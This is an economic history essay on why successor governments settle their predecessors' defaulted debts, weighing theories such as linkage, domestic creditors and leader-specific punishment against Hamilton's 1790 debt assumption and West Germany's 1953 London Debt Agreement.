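Creditors' countries can withhold more than the freedom to trade. Under linkage, they make settling the old debt one of the conditions for recognition, aid or membership of an organization. Bulow and Rogoff don't model recognition or membership, but they note that their basic bargain is the same whether courts or politicians impose the penalties.

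Suppose joining an organization is worth $80 million to a successor, and the creditors' country would gain $20 million from its joining. If the two are equally good bargainers, they split the total gain of $100 million evenly, so the successor pays $30 million to the old bondholders and keeps $50 million. If the creditors' country would gain $60 million, the payment falls to $10 million. If that country would gain $100 million, the successor can hold out for being paid $10 million itself. Bulow and Rogoff describe a similar possibility, in which debtors and banks exploit a creditor country's interest in trade to get money from its taxpayers, for instance through tax breaks for the banks.

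If linkage drives payment, a successor should pay when it is offered something it wants, even if the debt has gone unpaid for decades. Timing should matter more for membership or recognition than for trade. Creditors can threaten trade again every year, but recognition is awkward to withdraw, so their government has the most leverage just before granting it. The successor should also pay mainly citizens of the country with the leverage, whereas one that wanted to rebuild its credit generally would have less reason to favor one nationality.

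A defender of the reputation account can reply that lenders watch such settlements too. A government may gain both recognition and better credit from the same payment, and the order of events won't show which one it wanted. Creditors' governments also have other business with a new regime and may not want to delay that business for bondholders.

The bargaining model itself explains delay poorly. In it, both sides know everything relevant, so they agree at once, and Bulow and Rogoff accept that this rules out open repudiation and drawn-out talks. But in a sample of 90 defaults that Aguiar and Amador cite, settlement took eight years on average. Linkage can account for some of this delay if creditors' governments had nothing to offer in the meantime. Otherwise the two sides must have misjudged each other, or had reasons to wait that the model leaves out.

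### Creditors at home

Citizens often own some of their government's debt, but the theories so far treat the debtor as a single actor facing foreigners. Suppose the debt comes to $1,000 per taxpayer, of which foreigners hold $600 and the richest fifth of taxpayers hold the rest, or $2,000 each. If the government repays in full by taxing everyone equally, each taxpayer in the richest fifth gains $1,000 and every other taxpayer loses $1,000. A government that answers to the majority would therefore refuse to repay, while one that depends on the rich for votes, loans or an army would pay.

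A successor government's choice then depends on whether its supporters own the old bonds. If they do, they should want the government to pay promptly and perhaps in full. If the revolution drove the bondholders out, nobody at home will press for payment. Who originally lent the money matters little, because bonds change hands, and a debt becomes safer when influential citizens buy it.

Default can also hurt people who own no bonds, by ruining banks. A bank with $10 million of capital might have $100 million of assets, including $15 million of government bonds. If the government cuts the value of those bonds in half, the bank loses $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million of capital. To restore its old ratio of assets to capital, it would have to shrink to $25 million of assets. A bank with the same assets and bonds but $25 million of capital would only have to shrink to $70 million to restore its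 own ratio.

Gennaioli and colleagues build a model on this mechanism. In their model, better legal protection for investors lets banks borrow more, which makes a government default more destructive. They also examined emerging and developed countries from 1980 to 2005. Private credit fell sharply after defaults, and it fell further where banks held more government debt and where creditors had stronger legal rights. Default was also less likely in those countries. Since a banking crisis could have caused both the default and the fall in credit, they controlled for earlier crises and for investors' prior assessments of default risk. The results held up, which is good evidence that default itself does damage, though data of this kind can't be conclusive.

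A government might try to pay only its own citizens. This is hard when bonds trade freely, because a foreigner who expects nothing can sell to a local buyer who expects to be paid. Defaulting on everyone and then rescuing domestic banks is also hard, because a government that has just defaulted can't easily borrow the money. Foreign creditors may get paid because the government can't separate them from the creditors it wants to protect.

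Cambridge Judge Business School's *Can bond vigilantes be reassured by a higher economic cost of default* describes a model in which a government can carry more debt without setting off a panic if it owes more to creditors whose losses would hurt the economy. But that government also suffers more if a real crisis forces it to default. By the same logic, a government could bind its successors by selling its bonds to domestic banks.

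The bank mechanism is much weaker for a debt that has been in default for decades, because banks have already written off their losses and refusing to pay does them no further harm. The theory best explains why successors repay debts that are still being serviced, or that citizens still hold in large amounts, when they take power. It doesn't explain why a successor would settle an old debt owed almost entirely to foreigners.

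### A new ruler with a clean record

Outsiders might also aim their punishment at the ruler who broke the promise and end it once that ruler has gone. McGillivray and Smith (2000) work out the consequences of this approach in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*.

Two countries deal with each other repeatedly, and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Under the usual threat, a country that cheats once never gets cooperation again, so it gains 1 point today and loses 1 in every later period. The threat deters cheating only if the country values each period at least half as much as the one before it.

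The other country might refuse to cooperate only while the cheating leader stays in office. The citizens can then restore cooperation by removing him. If they value the next period at 90 percent of this one, they gain by removing him as long as they lose less than 9 points in doing so. A leader whose office is worth 10 points a period has much more to lose than the country does, so he will cooperate even if he values the next period at only a tenth of this one. This holds even if the cheating is popular. The citizens come out ahead if their leader cheats and they then dismiss him, provided they lose less than 1 point by dismissing him.

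When a dictator is too hard for citizens to remove, however, the theory predicts that punishment will last until the dictator dies or loses power, and that relations will then recover quickly. In McGillivray and Smith's example, Gulf states that had cut economic ties with Jordan offered it support as soon as King Hussein died in 1999, though his son seemed unlikely to change much.

For debt, this means that lenders stop lending to the ruler who defaulted but will lend to the next one. A successor can borrow without settling its predecessor's debt, so it has no reason to settle. In the signaling model it does have a reason, because lenders can't tell whether the new government is any better than the old one. Under leader-specific punishment, lenders don't need to know this, because they are punishing conduct and the new ruler hasn't done anything yet.

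But an unpaid debt remains after the ruler who defaulted on it has gone. Creditors present the claim to the successor, and if lenders treat a refusal as the successor's own default, the successor will soon lose its clean record. The theory doesn't address whether lenders should treat it that way. It fits a finished act by the old ruler better than a debt the successor has to keep refusing to pay. The Latin American states that defaulted in the 1820s still had to settle before they could borrow again, long after the original defaulters had gone.

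Lenders also have reason to be wary of a new government. *Heterogeneous Borrowers in Quantitative Models of Sovereign Default* (Hatchondo, Martinez and Sapriza) shows that a change in the type of policymaker can itself trigger a default, though this is likely only when politics has been fairly stable and the economy is weak. Stability presumably matters because lenders let debts grow large only when they expect a trusted government to stay in power.

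A general rule of forgiving inherited debts would also be expensive for borrowers. If a government had a 10 percent chance of falling each year and its successor owed nothing, lenders who could earn 5 percent safely would charge about 17 percent. Existing creditors therefore want debts to outlast governments. New lenders have less reason to want this, because a successor that refuses the old debt has more money left to repay them. So a clean slate is most plausible where new lenders compete for business and old creditors can't obstruct them.

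### What each account predicts

Several of these incentives can act on a government at once. They are easiest to tell apart by who receives the money and what the successor wanted when it paid.

| Account | Which successors pay | When | How much | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signaling | Patient ones with a lasting need for credit | Shortly before they borrow again | Slightly more than an unreliable government would pay | Holders of the defaulted debt, whatever their nationality |
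| Spillover | Those that need foreigners' trust, even if they don't need loans | When they seek investment or agreements | Enough to persuade those foreigners | Creditors whose treatment those foreigners watch |
| Direct penalties | Those with trade or assets that creditors can disrupt | When creditors can act on the threat | At most the cost of the disruption | Creditors with access to courts or legislators |
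| Linkage | Those that want something from creditors' governments | When it is on offer | Less if the creditors' government also wants the deal | Mainly citizens of the country offering it |
| Domestic creditors | Those whose supporters or banks hold the debt | Soon after taking power | Up to the full amount | Holders at home, and foreigners if the government can't separate them |
| Clean slate | None, for a predecessor's default | Never | Nothing | Nobody |

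## The United States in 1790: Hamilton's assumption of the states' debts

The Americans fought their War of Independence (1775–83) largely on credit. The Continental Congress, which ran the war, had no power to tax. It printed paper money, borrowed in France, Spain and Holland, and gave soldiers and suppliers certificates promising later payment. The thirteen states also ran up war debts. In 1789 a federal government with a new constitution and the power to tax replaced the old one and inherited its debts.

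Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, added up these debts in January 1790. His figures, reprinted in 1837 in the U.S. Treasury's *Reports of the Secretary of the Treasury of the United States*, show that the federal government owed $54.1 million, with $11.7 million owed on foreign loans and $42.4 million on domestic debt. About $13 million of the domestic debt was unpaid interest. Hamilton estimated that the states owed another $25 million, though several had not sent in their accounts. Interest on the total would have cost $4.59 million a year at the existing rates, while he expected the rest of the government to cost $600,000.

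By 1790 the United States had been in default for years. The old Congress could only ask the states for money, and Financial History (2017) reports that it collected 20 percent of what it asked for in 1785 and 2 percent in 1786. Hall and Sargent (2013), in *Fiscal Discriminations in Three Wars*, report that Congress owed $2 million in interest in 1784 and had total revenue of $723,000. It mostly stopped paying interest to its own citizens. Garber (1991), in *Alexander Hamilton's Market Based Debt Reduction Plan*, calculates that it also missed about $1.4 million of principal due to France between 1787 and 1789.

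Federal debt traded at around 20 cents on the dollar for much of the 1780s, and state debt fell as low as 10. These prices attracted people with spare cash. In January 1784 Abigail Adams wrote to her husband John, the future president, that state notes were a better investment than the farmland he wanted. She gave their price as 7 shillings in the pound, or 35 percent of face value, in the letter, reprinted in NC State University's *Excerpts on Public Credit* (2021). At that price, a note paying 6 percent on its face value would return 17 percent a year for as long as the state kept paying.

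### Hamilton's case for paying

In his *First Report on Public Credit*, Hamilton gave Congress a practical and a moral reason to repay the debt. The practical reason was the need to borrow for war. He argued that every nation sometimes has to borrow, especially when a foreign power attacks it, and that a country with little capital of its own needs loans most. If lenders doubt that it will repay them, it pays more for every loan and for everything it buys on credit. Hamilton had seen this as George Washington's aide. Garber notes that the army nearly dissolved at crucial moments because it could not get supplies on credit. He also notes that borrowing for war is the most important reason for repayment in all of Hamilton's writing on the debt.

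The moral reason was that the country had made repeated, solemn promises in exchange for its independence. Hamilton called the debt "the price of liberty" and held that good faith rested on moral principles that did not depend on expediency. He blamed the years of default on the necessities of war, inexperience and a "defective constitution" that had since been replaced. This excuse was shrewd because it suggested to lenders that the old government had been unable to pay rather than unwilling. It also meant that a default by the new government would be more damaging, since that government would have no such excuse.

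Hamilton expected some benefits even if the country never borrowed again. Coin was scarce, and he thought bonds would circulate almost as money once a dependable tax funded the interest. Merchants would then have more capital, interest rates would fall, and land values would recover, having fallen by a quarter to a half in most states since the Revolution. Reputation models of sovereign debt leave out this motive, which gave the government a reason to pay its own citizens regardless of what foreign lenders thought.

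### Soldiers and speculators

Many soldiers and farmers had sold their certificates for a few shillings per pound of face value, and Congress had to decide whether to pay the buyers in full. Americans called any plan to treat buyers and original holders differently "discrimination". One such plan would have paid buyers only what they had spent, plus interest.

Hamilton thought this was a breach of contract. A certificate promised payment to its first owner or to anyone he transferred it to, and the buyer had paid the going price and taken a risk that, in Hamilton's words, "turned on little less than a revolution in government". If the seller had a grievance, it was against the government that had failed to pay him. Also, no one could tell which sellers had been desperate and which had lost faith or wanted the money for some other venture.

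Repaying buyers at cost would also, perversely, have paid some holders less for trusting the government longer. Suppose two men each bought a certificate at 3 shillings in the pound, and one kept his while the other sold last month at 9. The man who kept his certificate would get 3 shillings in the pound, while the new owner of the other would get 9.

On policy grounds, Hamilton argued that if a government might later question how a bondholder had acquired his bond, buyers would pay less for all bonds, including those that soldiers had never sold. Lenders would also charge more for new loans to cover the risk.

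James Madison, then a congressman from Virginia, proposed a compromise on February 11, 1790. The present holder of a certificate would get the highest price the certificates had reached in the market, and the original holder would get the rest. If a veteran had sold a $100 certificate for $15 and the highest market price was $50, the speculator would receive $50, more than three times what he had paid, and the veteran would receive the other $50. Madison admitted that this was imperfect justice, but he thought it worse to tax men who had lost up to seven-eighths of what they were owed to pay those who had gained it. He believed the government could identify the original holders from the certificates and its own records.

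Madison's plan would not have saved the government any money, since it divided the same $100 between two people. Its effect on future borrowing is therefore less obvious than Hamilton suggested. A buyer who expected such a rule would offer a desperate lender less for his claim, but the lender would keep a right to the remainder. He would lose the ability to turn his whole claim into cash at once, which mattered a great deal to Hamilton, who wanted the debt to circulate as money.

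Madison was also in an awkward position. In 1783 he had served with Hamilton on the committee that drafted an address to the states. The address warned against discriminating among creditors, and Hamilton quoted it in his report.

The law also supported the plan's opponents. The Constitution made the old government's debts "as valid" against the new one as they had been before. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Domestic Debt* debate of February 22, William Smith of South Carolina added that Congress had openly invited people to buy the certificates, and that penalizing them afterwards would make a lawful act unlawful in retrospect. James Jackson of Georgia, however, called speculators "rapacious wolves". He had once leaned against discrimination, but said, according to Gales & Seaton's *History of Debates in Congress*, that the speculation that followed Hamilton's report had almost converted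 him.

The House rejected Madison's motion that day by 36 votes to 13. It is uncertain how many certificates had changed hands by then. The First Federal Congress Project's *Birth of the Nation* says that the original owners no longer held most of them. Hamilton later doubted that even a third had been sold when Congress took up the question, though he had strong reason to prefer a low figure.

### Taking on the states' debts

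The federal government succeeded the old Congress, and the Constitution required it to honor that Congress's debts. No rule of succession obliged it to pay the states' debts, because the states still existed, still had some power to tax, and had borrowed the money themselves. In his *Speech to Congress on Debt* of April 22, Madison recalled that someone at the Constitutional Convention had proposed that the federal government assume the states' debts, and that the convention had left this out of the Constitution.

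Hamilton replied that the states had borrowed for the same war. Many of their debts had begun as obligations of the Union that the states had taken over, so the federal government had a closer connection to them than it seemed. But his main arguments were about taxes and politics.

The total to be raised would be the same whether one government paid the debts or fourteen did, but fourteen governments would compete for a small number of good taxes. The Constitution required federal excises to be uniform, so if one state already taxed rum heavily, Congress would have to either not tax rum anywhere or add a second tax on rum in that state. States were also badly placed to raise the money. The Constitution had given import duties to the federal government, and a state that taxed consumption heavily would hurt its own trade while its neighbors' went untaxed.

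Creditors would also be divided if the states and the federal government each paid their own debts. Those who relied on state taxes would resent federal taxes and might work against them. If one treasury paid everybody, Hamilton wrote, creditors would "unite in the support of the fiscal arrangements of the Government". In the domestic-creditor theory, a government pays its debt because its supporters already hold it, whereas Hamilton hoped to win the holders' support by paying them.

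States that had already paid down their debts objected that their citizens would now pay federal taxes to relieve states that had done less. Milestone Documents' *Alexander Hamilton* reports that most southern states had paid off a substantial part of their debts. They had done so through heavy taxation, with direct taxes in the states rising five- to tenfold after the war. The relief was also uneven. Congress eventually agreed to take over as much as $4 million each from Massachusetts and South Carolina, together 37 percent of the total, and no more than $300,000 from Georgia. Virginia, the home of the leading opponents, was still allowed up to $3.5 million.

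Hamilton answered by proposing a final settlement of accounts, in which the federal government would credit each state with everything it had spent on the war and charge it for whatever debt the Union took over. A state that had taxed itself to pay its creditors would come out ahead. This was fair in principle, but those states would have to accept the burden at once and trust commissioners to compensate them later, under rules that nobody had yet agreed on.

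The House repeatedly voted down assumption. The only firsthand account of how it finally passed is Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson's *Memorandum on the Compromise of 1790*, probably written in 1792. Jefferson wrote that he met Hamilton outside the president's door and that Hamilton looked "sombre, haggard, and dejected". Hamilton told him that without assumption, the New England states might leave the Union and he himself would resign. Jefferson invited Hamilton and Madison to dinner the next day.

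Over dinner Madison agreed to stop fighting the measure hard, though he would still vote against it. Because it would be a "bitter" pill for the South, the three men settled on moving the capital to the Potomac River in return. Two congressmen from districts on the river, Alexander White and Richard Bland Lee, changed their votes. Hamilton agreed to win over Pennsylvania, which got the temporary capital in Philadelphia. Historians accept the outline of this story, though Jefferson seems to have confused some details.

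By the time Jefferson wrote his memorandum, he regretted his part in assumption. He called it unjust and said that Hamilton had used it to buy a following through "corrupt services to many". The result, he said, was a "Speculating phalanx" in and out of Congress that went on to pass Hamilton's other measures, including a national bank. Jefferson named none of the people who supposedly profited, so the memorandum is weak evidence of bribery, but it describes Hamilton's political aim fairly accurately. Hamilton had said in his report that he wanted the creditors' support. He considered that support a foundation for stable government, while Jefferson thought he was buying a faction with public money.

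The vote also complicates any theory that treats the government as a single actor weighing the gains from paying. A majority of the House opposed assumption until two members changed sides because of where the capital would be.

### What the creditors received

Hamilton thought that paying full interest on the whole debt would require taxes so heavy that they would harm the creditors themselves, since they could rely less on a country that had strained its resources to pay them. He did not say that full interest was beyond the country's means. He proposed asking the creditors for easier terms, but insisted that their consent be "voluntary in fact, as well as in name", and offered them several options. They could, for example, take a third of their claim in western land at 20 cents an acre, accept 4 percent interest with some land as compensation, or choose among several kinds of annuity.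 He justified the lower interest by forecasting that the market rate would drop to 5 percent within five years and 4 percent within twenty.

In the act of August 4, 1790, the U.S. Congress dropped most of the options Hamilton had proposed offering creditors, but it kept one of his main ideas, delaying interest on part of the debt. For the principal of the federal domestic debt, a creditor received two-thirds in bonds that paid 6 percent immediately and one-third in "deferred" bonds that began paying 6 percent in 1801. For unpaid interest, he received bonds paying 3 percent. The government was never required to pay off the 6 percent bonds, and it could do so only gradually.

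Congress offered to take over up to $21.5 million of state debt. It treated a third of each claim as unpaid interest, which is close to the proportion in the federal domestic debt. Someone who handed in $900 of state debt received three bonds. The last two columns of the table show the bonds' value at the start of 1792, when interest on them began, to an investor wanting a 6 percent return and to one wanting 9 percent. Both columns assume that the government keeps paying interest and never repays the principal.

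| New bond | Face value | Interest per year | Worth at 6 percent | Worth at 9 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 percent | $400 | $24 | $400 | $267 |
| Deferred 6 percent | $200 | Nothing until 1801, then $12 | $118 | $61 |
| 3 percent | $300 | $9 | $150 | $100 |
| Total | $900 | $33, then $45 | $668 | $428 |

The face value was still $900, so Hamilton could say that the government had honored the debt in full. But the old debt had generally carried 6 percent interest, or $54 a year, and the creditor now got $33. Discounting the new payments at 6 percent gives a haircut of 26 percent. The haircut was about the same for a typical holder of federal certificates who was owed years of interest.

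A speculator who had bought the $900 of state paper at 10 cents on the dollar still did very well. He had spent $90 and now collected more than a third of that every year.

Garber puts the loss much higher. In November 1790, the new bonds that a creditor received for $100 of federal principal sold for $55.42. Garber concludes that Hamilton had in effect written off a large part of the debt while defending full repayment, and compares the exchange to the Brady plan of 1989, under which banks swapped their loans to poorer countries for safer bonds worth less. But at $55.42, the bonds would have returned almost 9 percent a year if paid as promised, so much of the discount came from investors' doubts about a government that had hardly begun to pay. The terms themselves cut the value of principal by about 15 percent, measured at the old interest rate, and the value of unpaid interest by half.

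Creditors did not have to accept the new bonds. The act left the rights of those who refused intact and paid them interest for 1791 at the same rate as everyone else. But it promised them nothing definite after that, while it pledged federal revenue to the new bonds. A creditor who held out for his full 6 percent would have kept a claim to more interest, with less assurance of being paid.

Foreign lenders got different treatment. Congress ordered the Treasury to pay them according to their contracts and authorized the president to borrow up to $12 million to do so. Hamilton reported that nobody disagreed with this. Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire defended the distinction in the House. Foreigners, he said, had lent "a hard dollar for every dollar", at low interest and with nothing to gain from the Revolution, whereas Americans had supplied overpriced goods or depreciated paper and had enjoyed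 the benefits of independence. Foreigners were also the lenders the country would most likely need for a large loan in its next war, so favoring them fits the reputation theories better than a theory in which governments look after creditors who vote.

Even so, foreign creditors bore some losses. The United States remained in arrears to France for several years after the act and paid no interest on the overdue interest, which Garber describes as a free loan. The French currency also lost value quickly between 1790 and 1795, so a payment that satisfied the contract could be worth less than the original loan.

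People who held the old Congress's paper money lost almost everything. By late 1779 Congress had issued about $200 million of these notes, each promising a Spanish silver dollar. In 1780 it cut their value to one-fortieth of face value, and in the act of 1790 the new Congress accepted them at one-hundredth, so $900 in notes bought $9 of new bonds. The new Congress rejected Madison's version of discrimination but discriminated heavily between kinds of debt, so Hall and Sargent reject the idea that discrimination lost in 1790.

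Hall and Sargent connect this to a result in economic theory, that the best policy for a government at its founding is to default on a grand scale once and then never again. The default frees it from old burdens, and its later good conduct lets it borrow. But it is hard to make anyone believe that the government won't default again. In their account, the Americans got around this by concentrating the default on paper money, a kind of debt that they did not want future governments to issue. Paper money's ruined reputation helped to discourage new issues, while the reputation of interest-bearing bonds improved. A successor that follows this example can refuse much of what it inherits and still borrow, if it pays the kind of creditor it will need again.

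### What the bond prices can show

In Garber's price series, a federal certificate with a face value of $100 cost $11.67 in January 1788, before the states had ratified the Constitution. It cost $23.33 in April 1789, as the new government took office, then $35 when Hamilton's report came out in January 1790 and $52.50 when the funding act passed in August.

More than half of that rise came before anyone outside the government had read Hamilton's plan. This timing doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the Constitution and how much to the decision to pay, because investors were guessing about both the whole time. They had reason to expect payment before they saw the plan, since the Constitution already contained the clause on old debts, and Hamilton wrote of a "general belief" that the new government would provide for them. Some of the gain in 1790 must reflect taxes that Congress was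 passing in the same months, rather than the decision to pay.

Sargent (2011), in *United States then, Europe now*, argues that the fiscal crisis ended mainly because of taxes. A "political revolution" moved the power to levy tariffs from the states to the federal government, which could then raise enough to carry a large debt. The old government had lacked that power, and its promises, however sincere, had been worth 20 cents on the dollar. If the new government had collected its tariffs and refused to pay the debt, its finances would have been even stronger, at least at first. Nobody can observe how much more it would then have had to pay to borrow.

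Assumption adds to the difficulty, because it was one of the measures that held the Union together. A united country with one customs service was a better risk for lenders. If Hamilton was right that New England might have left over the issue, they had reason to welcome assumption even if it was no evidence of the government's honesty. Assumption was also expensive. In December 1790 Hamilton had to ask Congress, in *Public Credit*, for new revenue to cover the interest on the states' debts, with payments starting in 1792. In a signaling model, such a sacrifice is evidence of reliability, but Hamilton had defended assumption mainly as a way to organize taxes and win over creditors.

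The prices of the new bonds are better evidence of creditworthiness, since they measure what investors thought of the government's own promises. Sambasivam (2016), in *What Do Bond Prices Tell Us about the Early Republic?*, uses prices that the economic historian Richard Sylla and two colleagues collected from contemporary newspapers. The 6 percent bonds rose above their face value by early 1792, so investors accepted a return of less than 6 percent from a government whose predecessor had been in default three years earlier. Sylla found that investors priced American bonds competitively with British ones, and that Europeans held a significant share of the American bonds.

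That peak somewhat overstates investors' confidence in the government, because investors in the new national bank could pay for three-quarters of their shares with 6 percent bonds, which increased demand for the bonds. Bond prices fell in Philadelphia, New York and London in the mid-1790s and had not recovered by the end of the decade. Sambasivam attributes the decline more to inflation than to doubt about repayment, and the debt grew only modestly, from $71 million in 1790 to $83 million in 1800. Even the bonds that paid only 3 percent never sold for less than 40 cents on the dollar.

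The policy also survived a change of party. Jefferson became president in 1801, and his administration kept paying the debt whose origins he had denounced. In 1804 it financed the Louisiana Purchase from France with $11.25 million of 6 percent bonds, which bankers sold in London and Amsterdam. Albert Gallatin, his Treasury secretary, advised Congress in 1807 to pay for wars by borrowing and to raise taxes only enough to cover the interest, a policy that depends on lenders expecting to be paid. Washington's government had established credit with lenders that its opponents also wanted to keep. However, Congress did not treat assumption as a precedent for rescuing states, and it left those that defaulted in the 1840s to deal with their own creditors.

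War with Britain in 1812 was the emergency that Hamilton had wanted to prepare for, and by then Madison was president. The government raised substantial sums, but borrowing was expensive despite its good record. It had to sell 6 percent bonds well below face value and issue Treasury notes, a practice that financiers had distrusted since the Revolution. British investors still held almost $4 million of the Louisiana bonds, and the Treasury sent them about $240,000 in interest each year of the war. It kept paying through a naval blockade, and after British troops burned the Treasury building in 1814. When some of the payments failed to clear that autumn, the Treasury secretary wrote to his bankers in London that he hoped they had advanced the money themselves, because otherwise American credit in Europe would suffer.

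## West Germany and the London Debt Agreement of 1953

In March 1951, while American, British and French troops still occupied West Germany, its government accepted responsibility for debts that Germans had incurred before the Second World War. The new state was less than two years old and governed only the western part of the former Reich, and Hitler's regime had defaulted on most of the loans. West Germany settled with its creditors in London in 1953 for about half of what they claimed. It was less free to refuse than the American Congress had been in 1790, but its creditors had stronger reasons to be generous.

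### What Germany owed

The most contentious loans grew out of the First World War. The victors had demanded reparations, and Germany raised two international loans as part of plans to make the payments manageable. The Dawes loan of 1924 brought in about 800 million marks at 7 percent interest, and the Young loan of 1930 about 1.2 billion at 5.5 percent. German states, cities and companies borrowed far more, mainly from Americans. *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (Guinnane 2004) reports that German cities alone took nearly 12 percent of the money that foreign borrowers raised on the American market from 1924 to 1929. Some cities spent their loans on harbors meant to attract companies from other cities.

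The Nazi government defaulted gradually. At first it let debtors keep paying in marks but limited how much of that money creditors could convert into foreign currency. From July 1933, bondholders received half of their interest in foreign currency and half in scrip, which they could sell to a state bank at half its face value, so they lost a quarter of their interest. In 1934 Germany stopped paying on the Dawes and Young loans altogether. It soon resumed payments to British holders because Britain had threatened it, and it gave the Swiss special terms in return for trade concessions. Creditors whose governments could hurt German trade did better than the Americans, who had lent the most.

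West Germany took on new debt after the war. The United States, and to a smaller extent Britain and France, supplied it with food, fuel and medicine, and later with Marshall Plan aid for its industry. Part of this aid was a gift and part a loan. By 1953 the Allies' claims for postwar aid stood at about 16.2 billion marks, more than the 13.5 billion marks of prewar debt.

### Why West Germany acknowledged the prewar debts

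The Federal Republic was the Reich's legal successor, so under the usual rule it inherited the Reich's own debts. It went further by accepting the debts of Prussia, a German state that the Allies had abolished, and the interest that had come due on Austrian government bonds while Austria was part of the Reich. It did not take over private companies' debts, but it promised to let the companies pay them and to provide the foreign currency.

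In return for accepting the debts, West Germany gained more control over its own affairs. In October 1950 the Allied High Commission (1950), through which the three Western powers supervised West Germany, wrote to Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. The Allies were about to let his government run its own foreign relations, and they wanted its foreign obligations clarified at the same time. They would relax their controls once the two sides had exchanged notes on the debts and Adenauer had promised to help share out scarce materials for defense.

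Adenauer's note accepting the debts is dated March 6, 1951. The first revision of the Occupation Statute, which set out the Allies' powers, has the same date in the US State Department's *Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany*. The dates match because, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Allies could issue the occupation documents they had prepared the previous fall once both sides had agreed on the wording of the debt assurance.

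This is a clear case of linkage, but West Germany also wanted loans. In 1949 John McCloy, the American high commissioner, had told the Germans that they could expect no more private credit until they had dealt with the old debts.

In his note, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement on the subject of certain German External Debts* (1951), Adenauer accepted liability on the understanding that the terms would reflect West Germany's reduced territory and "its capacity to pay". His other conditions were that the settlement not upset the German economy or drain its foreign currency, and that the parties revise it if Germany reunited.

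The Allies limited what Adenauer could write in this note. A month earlier, McCloy had described in *The United States High Commissioner for Germany to the Secretary of State* how Allied financial advisers went over the draft with Adenauer's aides. The advisers suggested that Adenauer sign nothing until the three governments had approved the text. The Germans also wanted to send a second letter, expressing hope of recovering property that other countries had seized in the war. The advisers urged them to drop or change it, warning that the Allied reply might cancel any political benefit from sending it. A committee of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, had approved both drafts, so the Germans had a say in the wording, but they were negotiating with governments that could veto it.

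The Allies also agreed to reduce their claims for postwar aid and give up their right to be repaid first if West Germany reached a satisfactory settlement with its prewar creditors. The United States gave up more than half of its $3.2 billion claim, and Britain accepted £150 million instead of £201.8 million (UK Treaty Series, 1959). The British government repeated the condition about prewar creditors in Parliament on the day of signing (Hansard, 1953).

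Under this offer, the Allies cut the aid debt by about 9.2 billion marks, more than the 7.5 billion West Germany owed on the prewar debts as finally settled. If West Germany would otherwise have had to repay the aid in full, it gained by settling with the old bondholders even if no one ever lent it money again. It might not have had to, since the United States had at first proposed forgiving all of the postwar aid, and only British objections prevented this. Still, American taxpayers were helping to pay private investors, and Senator Guy Gillette complained to the State Department about it.

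### East Germany

The Soviet occupation zone became a separate state, the German Democratic Republic, in 1949. It too had inherited part of the Reich's land and people, but it did not take on the Reich's debts. *The economic consequences of the London Debt Agreement*, by Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, reports that East German newspapers called the agreement a deal among war criminals, cooked up on Wall Street.

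Creditors' prospects depended on whether the debtor was now in West or East Germany. Someone who had bought the city of Frankfurt's bonds in 1928 could expect a settlement in the 1950s, but holders of Dresden's bonds had to wait for reunification.

East Germany had little to gain by paying. The Western powers had declared Adenauer's government the only one entitled to take over the Reich's rights and obligations, so they would not have recognized East Germany in return for payment. As a Soviet ally, East Germany also couldn't expect to borrow much from American bond buyers. The Soviet Union was also taking enough reparations from its zone to hold back the zone's recovery. The contrast with West Germany suggests that sharing a predecessor is not enough to make two successors pay. We can't tell from it whether loans or recognition mattered more to West Germany, because East Germany could expect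 neither.

### The bargaining in London

The main conference ran from February to August 1952, with representatives from 26 countries. Hermann Abs, a banker who had worked closely with the Nazi regime, led the German delegation. Everyone accepted from the start that West Germany should pay no more than it could afford, which in practice left the creditors a fixed sum to divide. Paying more to holders of Dawes bonds meant paying less to holders of Young bonds. The worst quarrels were therefore between groups of creditors, and between those groups and their own governments.

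The negotiators measured West Germany's ability to pay in foreign currency rather than in tax revenue. A government can raise marks by taxing its citizens, but an American bondholder wants dollars, and a country earns spare dollars only by selling more abroad than it buys. The economist John Maynard Keynes had raised this problem about the reparations of the 1920s. In London, even profitable German companies that could easily have paid in marks got relief, because their payments would have used up the same scarce dollars.

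Adenauer weakened this argument by promising large reparations to Israel and to Jewish organizations while Abs was pleading poverty. Creditors took the promise as a sign that Germany was acting in bad faith or could pay more. Adenauer described the payments to Israel as a moral duty, and Guinnane cites research that found no American pressure behind them. The historian Christoph Buchheim considers the prewar debts part of the same "moral burden". Adenauer may have seen them that way, but his delegation negotiated over the bonds on the basis of how much the country could transfer abroad.

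The creditors' governments were lenient because they wanted a stable, democratic West Germany on their side in the Cold War, and because the rest of Europe could hardly prosper without German industry. They also remembered the 1920s, when vague and enormous claims had given German governments a reason to look poor. The leniency was less welcome to private investors. The American government had pressed the bank J.P. Morgan to sell the Dawes loan, with a promise that the loan would rank ahead of Germany's other debts, and now went along with ignoring that promise. The historian Stephen Schuker points out that investors had to bear part of the cost of a change in foreign policy.

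The Germans asked for a clause that would let them suspend payment if their trade balance deteriorated. The Allies refused, fearing that a future government might discourage exports to trigger it. The parties agreed only to consult each other if West Germany ran into difficulties, and they excluded disputes over this promise from the jurisdiction of the agreement's arbitration tribunal.

West Germany and its creditors signed the agreement on February 27, 1953. The Bundestag at first rejected it because members disliked its implied praise for France's conduct as an occupier. It passed on a second vote, under what Guinnane calls "brutal American pressure".

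### The terms

The agreement reduced the total from 29.7 billion marks to 14.5 billion. The prewar debts fell by 44 percent and the postwar ones by 57 percent. Guinnane thinks the real reduction was larger, because the negotiators counted only 2.6 billion marks of unpaid interest on the prewar loans. Nineteen years of simple interest at only 3 percent a year would have come to about 7.7 billion.

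Suppose an American owned a $1,000 Dawes bond and, to keep the sums simple, received no interest from 1935 to 1952. The table shows how the reduction worked for this bond, using the terms in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on German External Debts* (1959).

| Part of the claim | Original contract | 1953 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | $1,000 at 7 percent, due in 1949 | $1,000 at 5.5 percent, due in 1969 |
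| Interest for 1935–44 | $700 | $500 in 20-year bonds paying 3 percent |
| Interest for 1945–52 | $560 | $400 in 20-year bonds paying 3 percent, issued only if Germany reunited |
| Total | $2,260 | $1,500, plus $400 on reunification |

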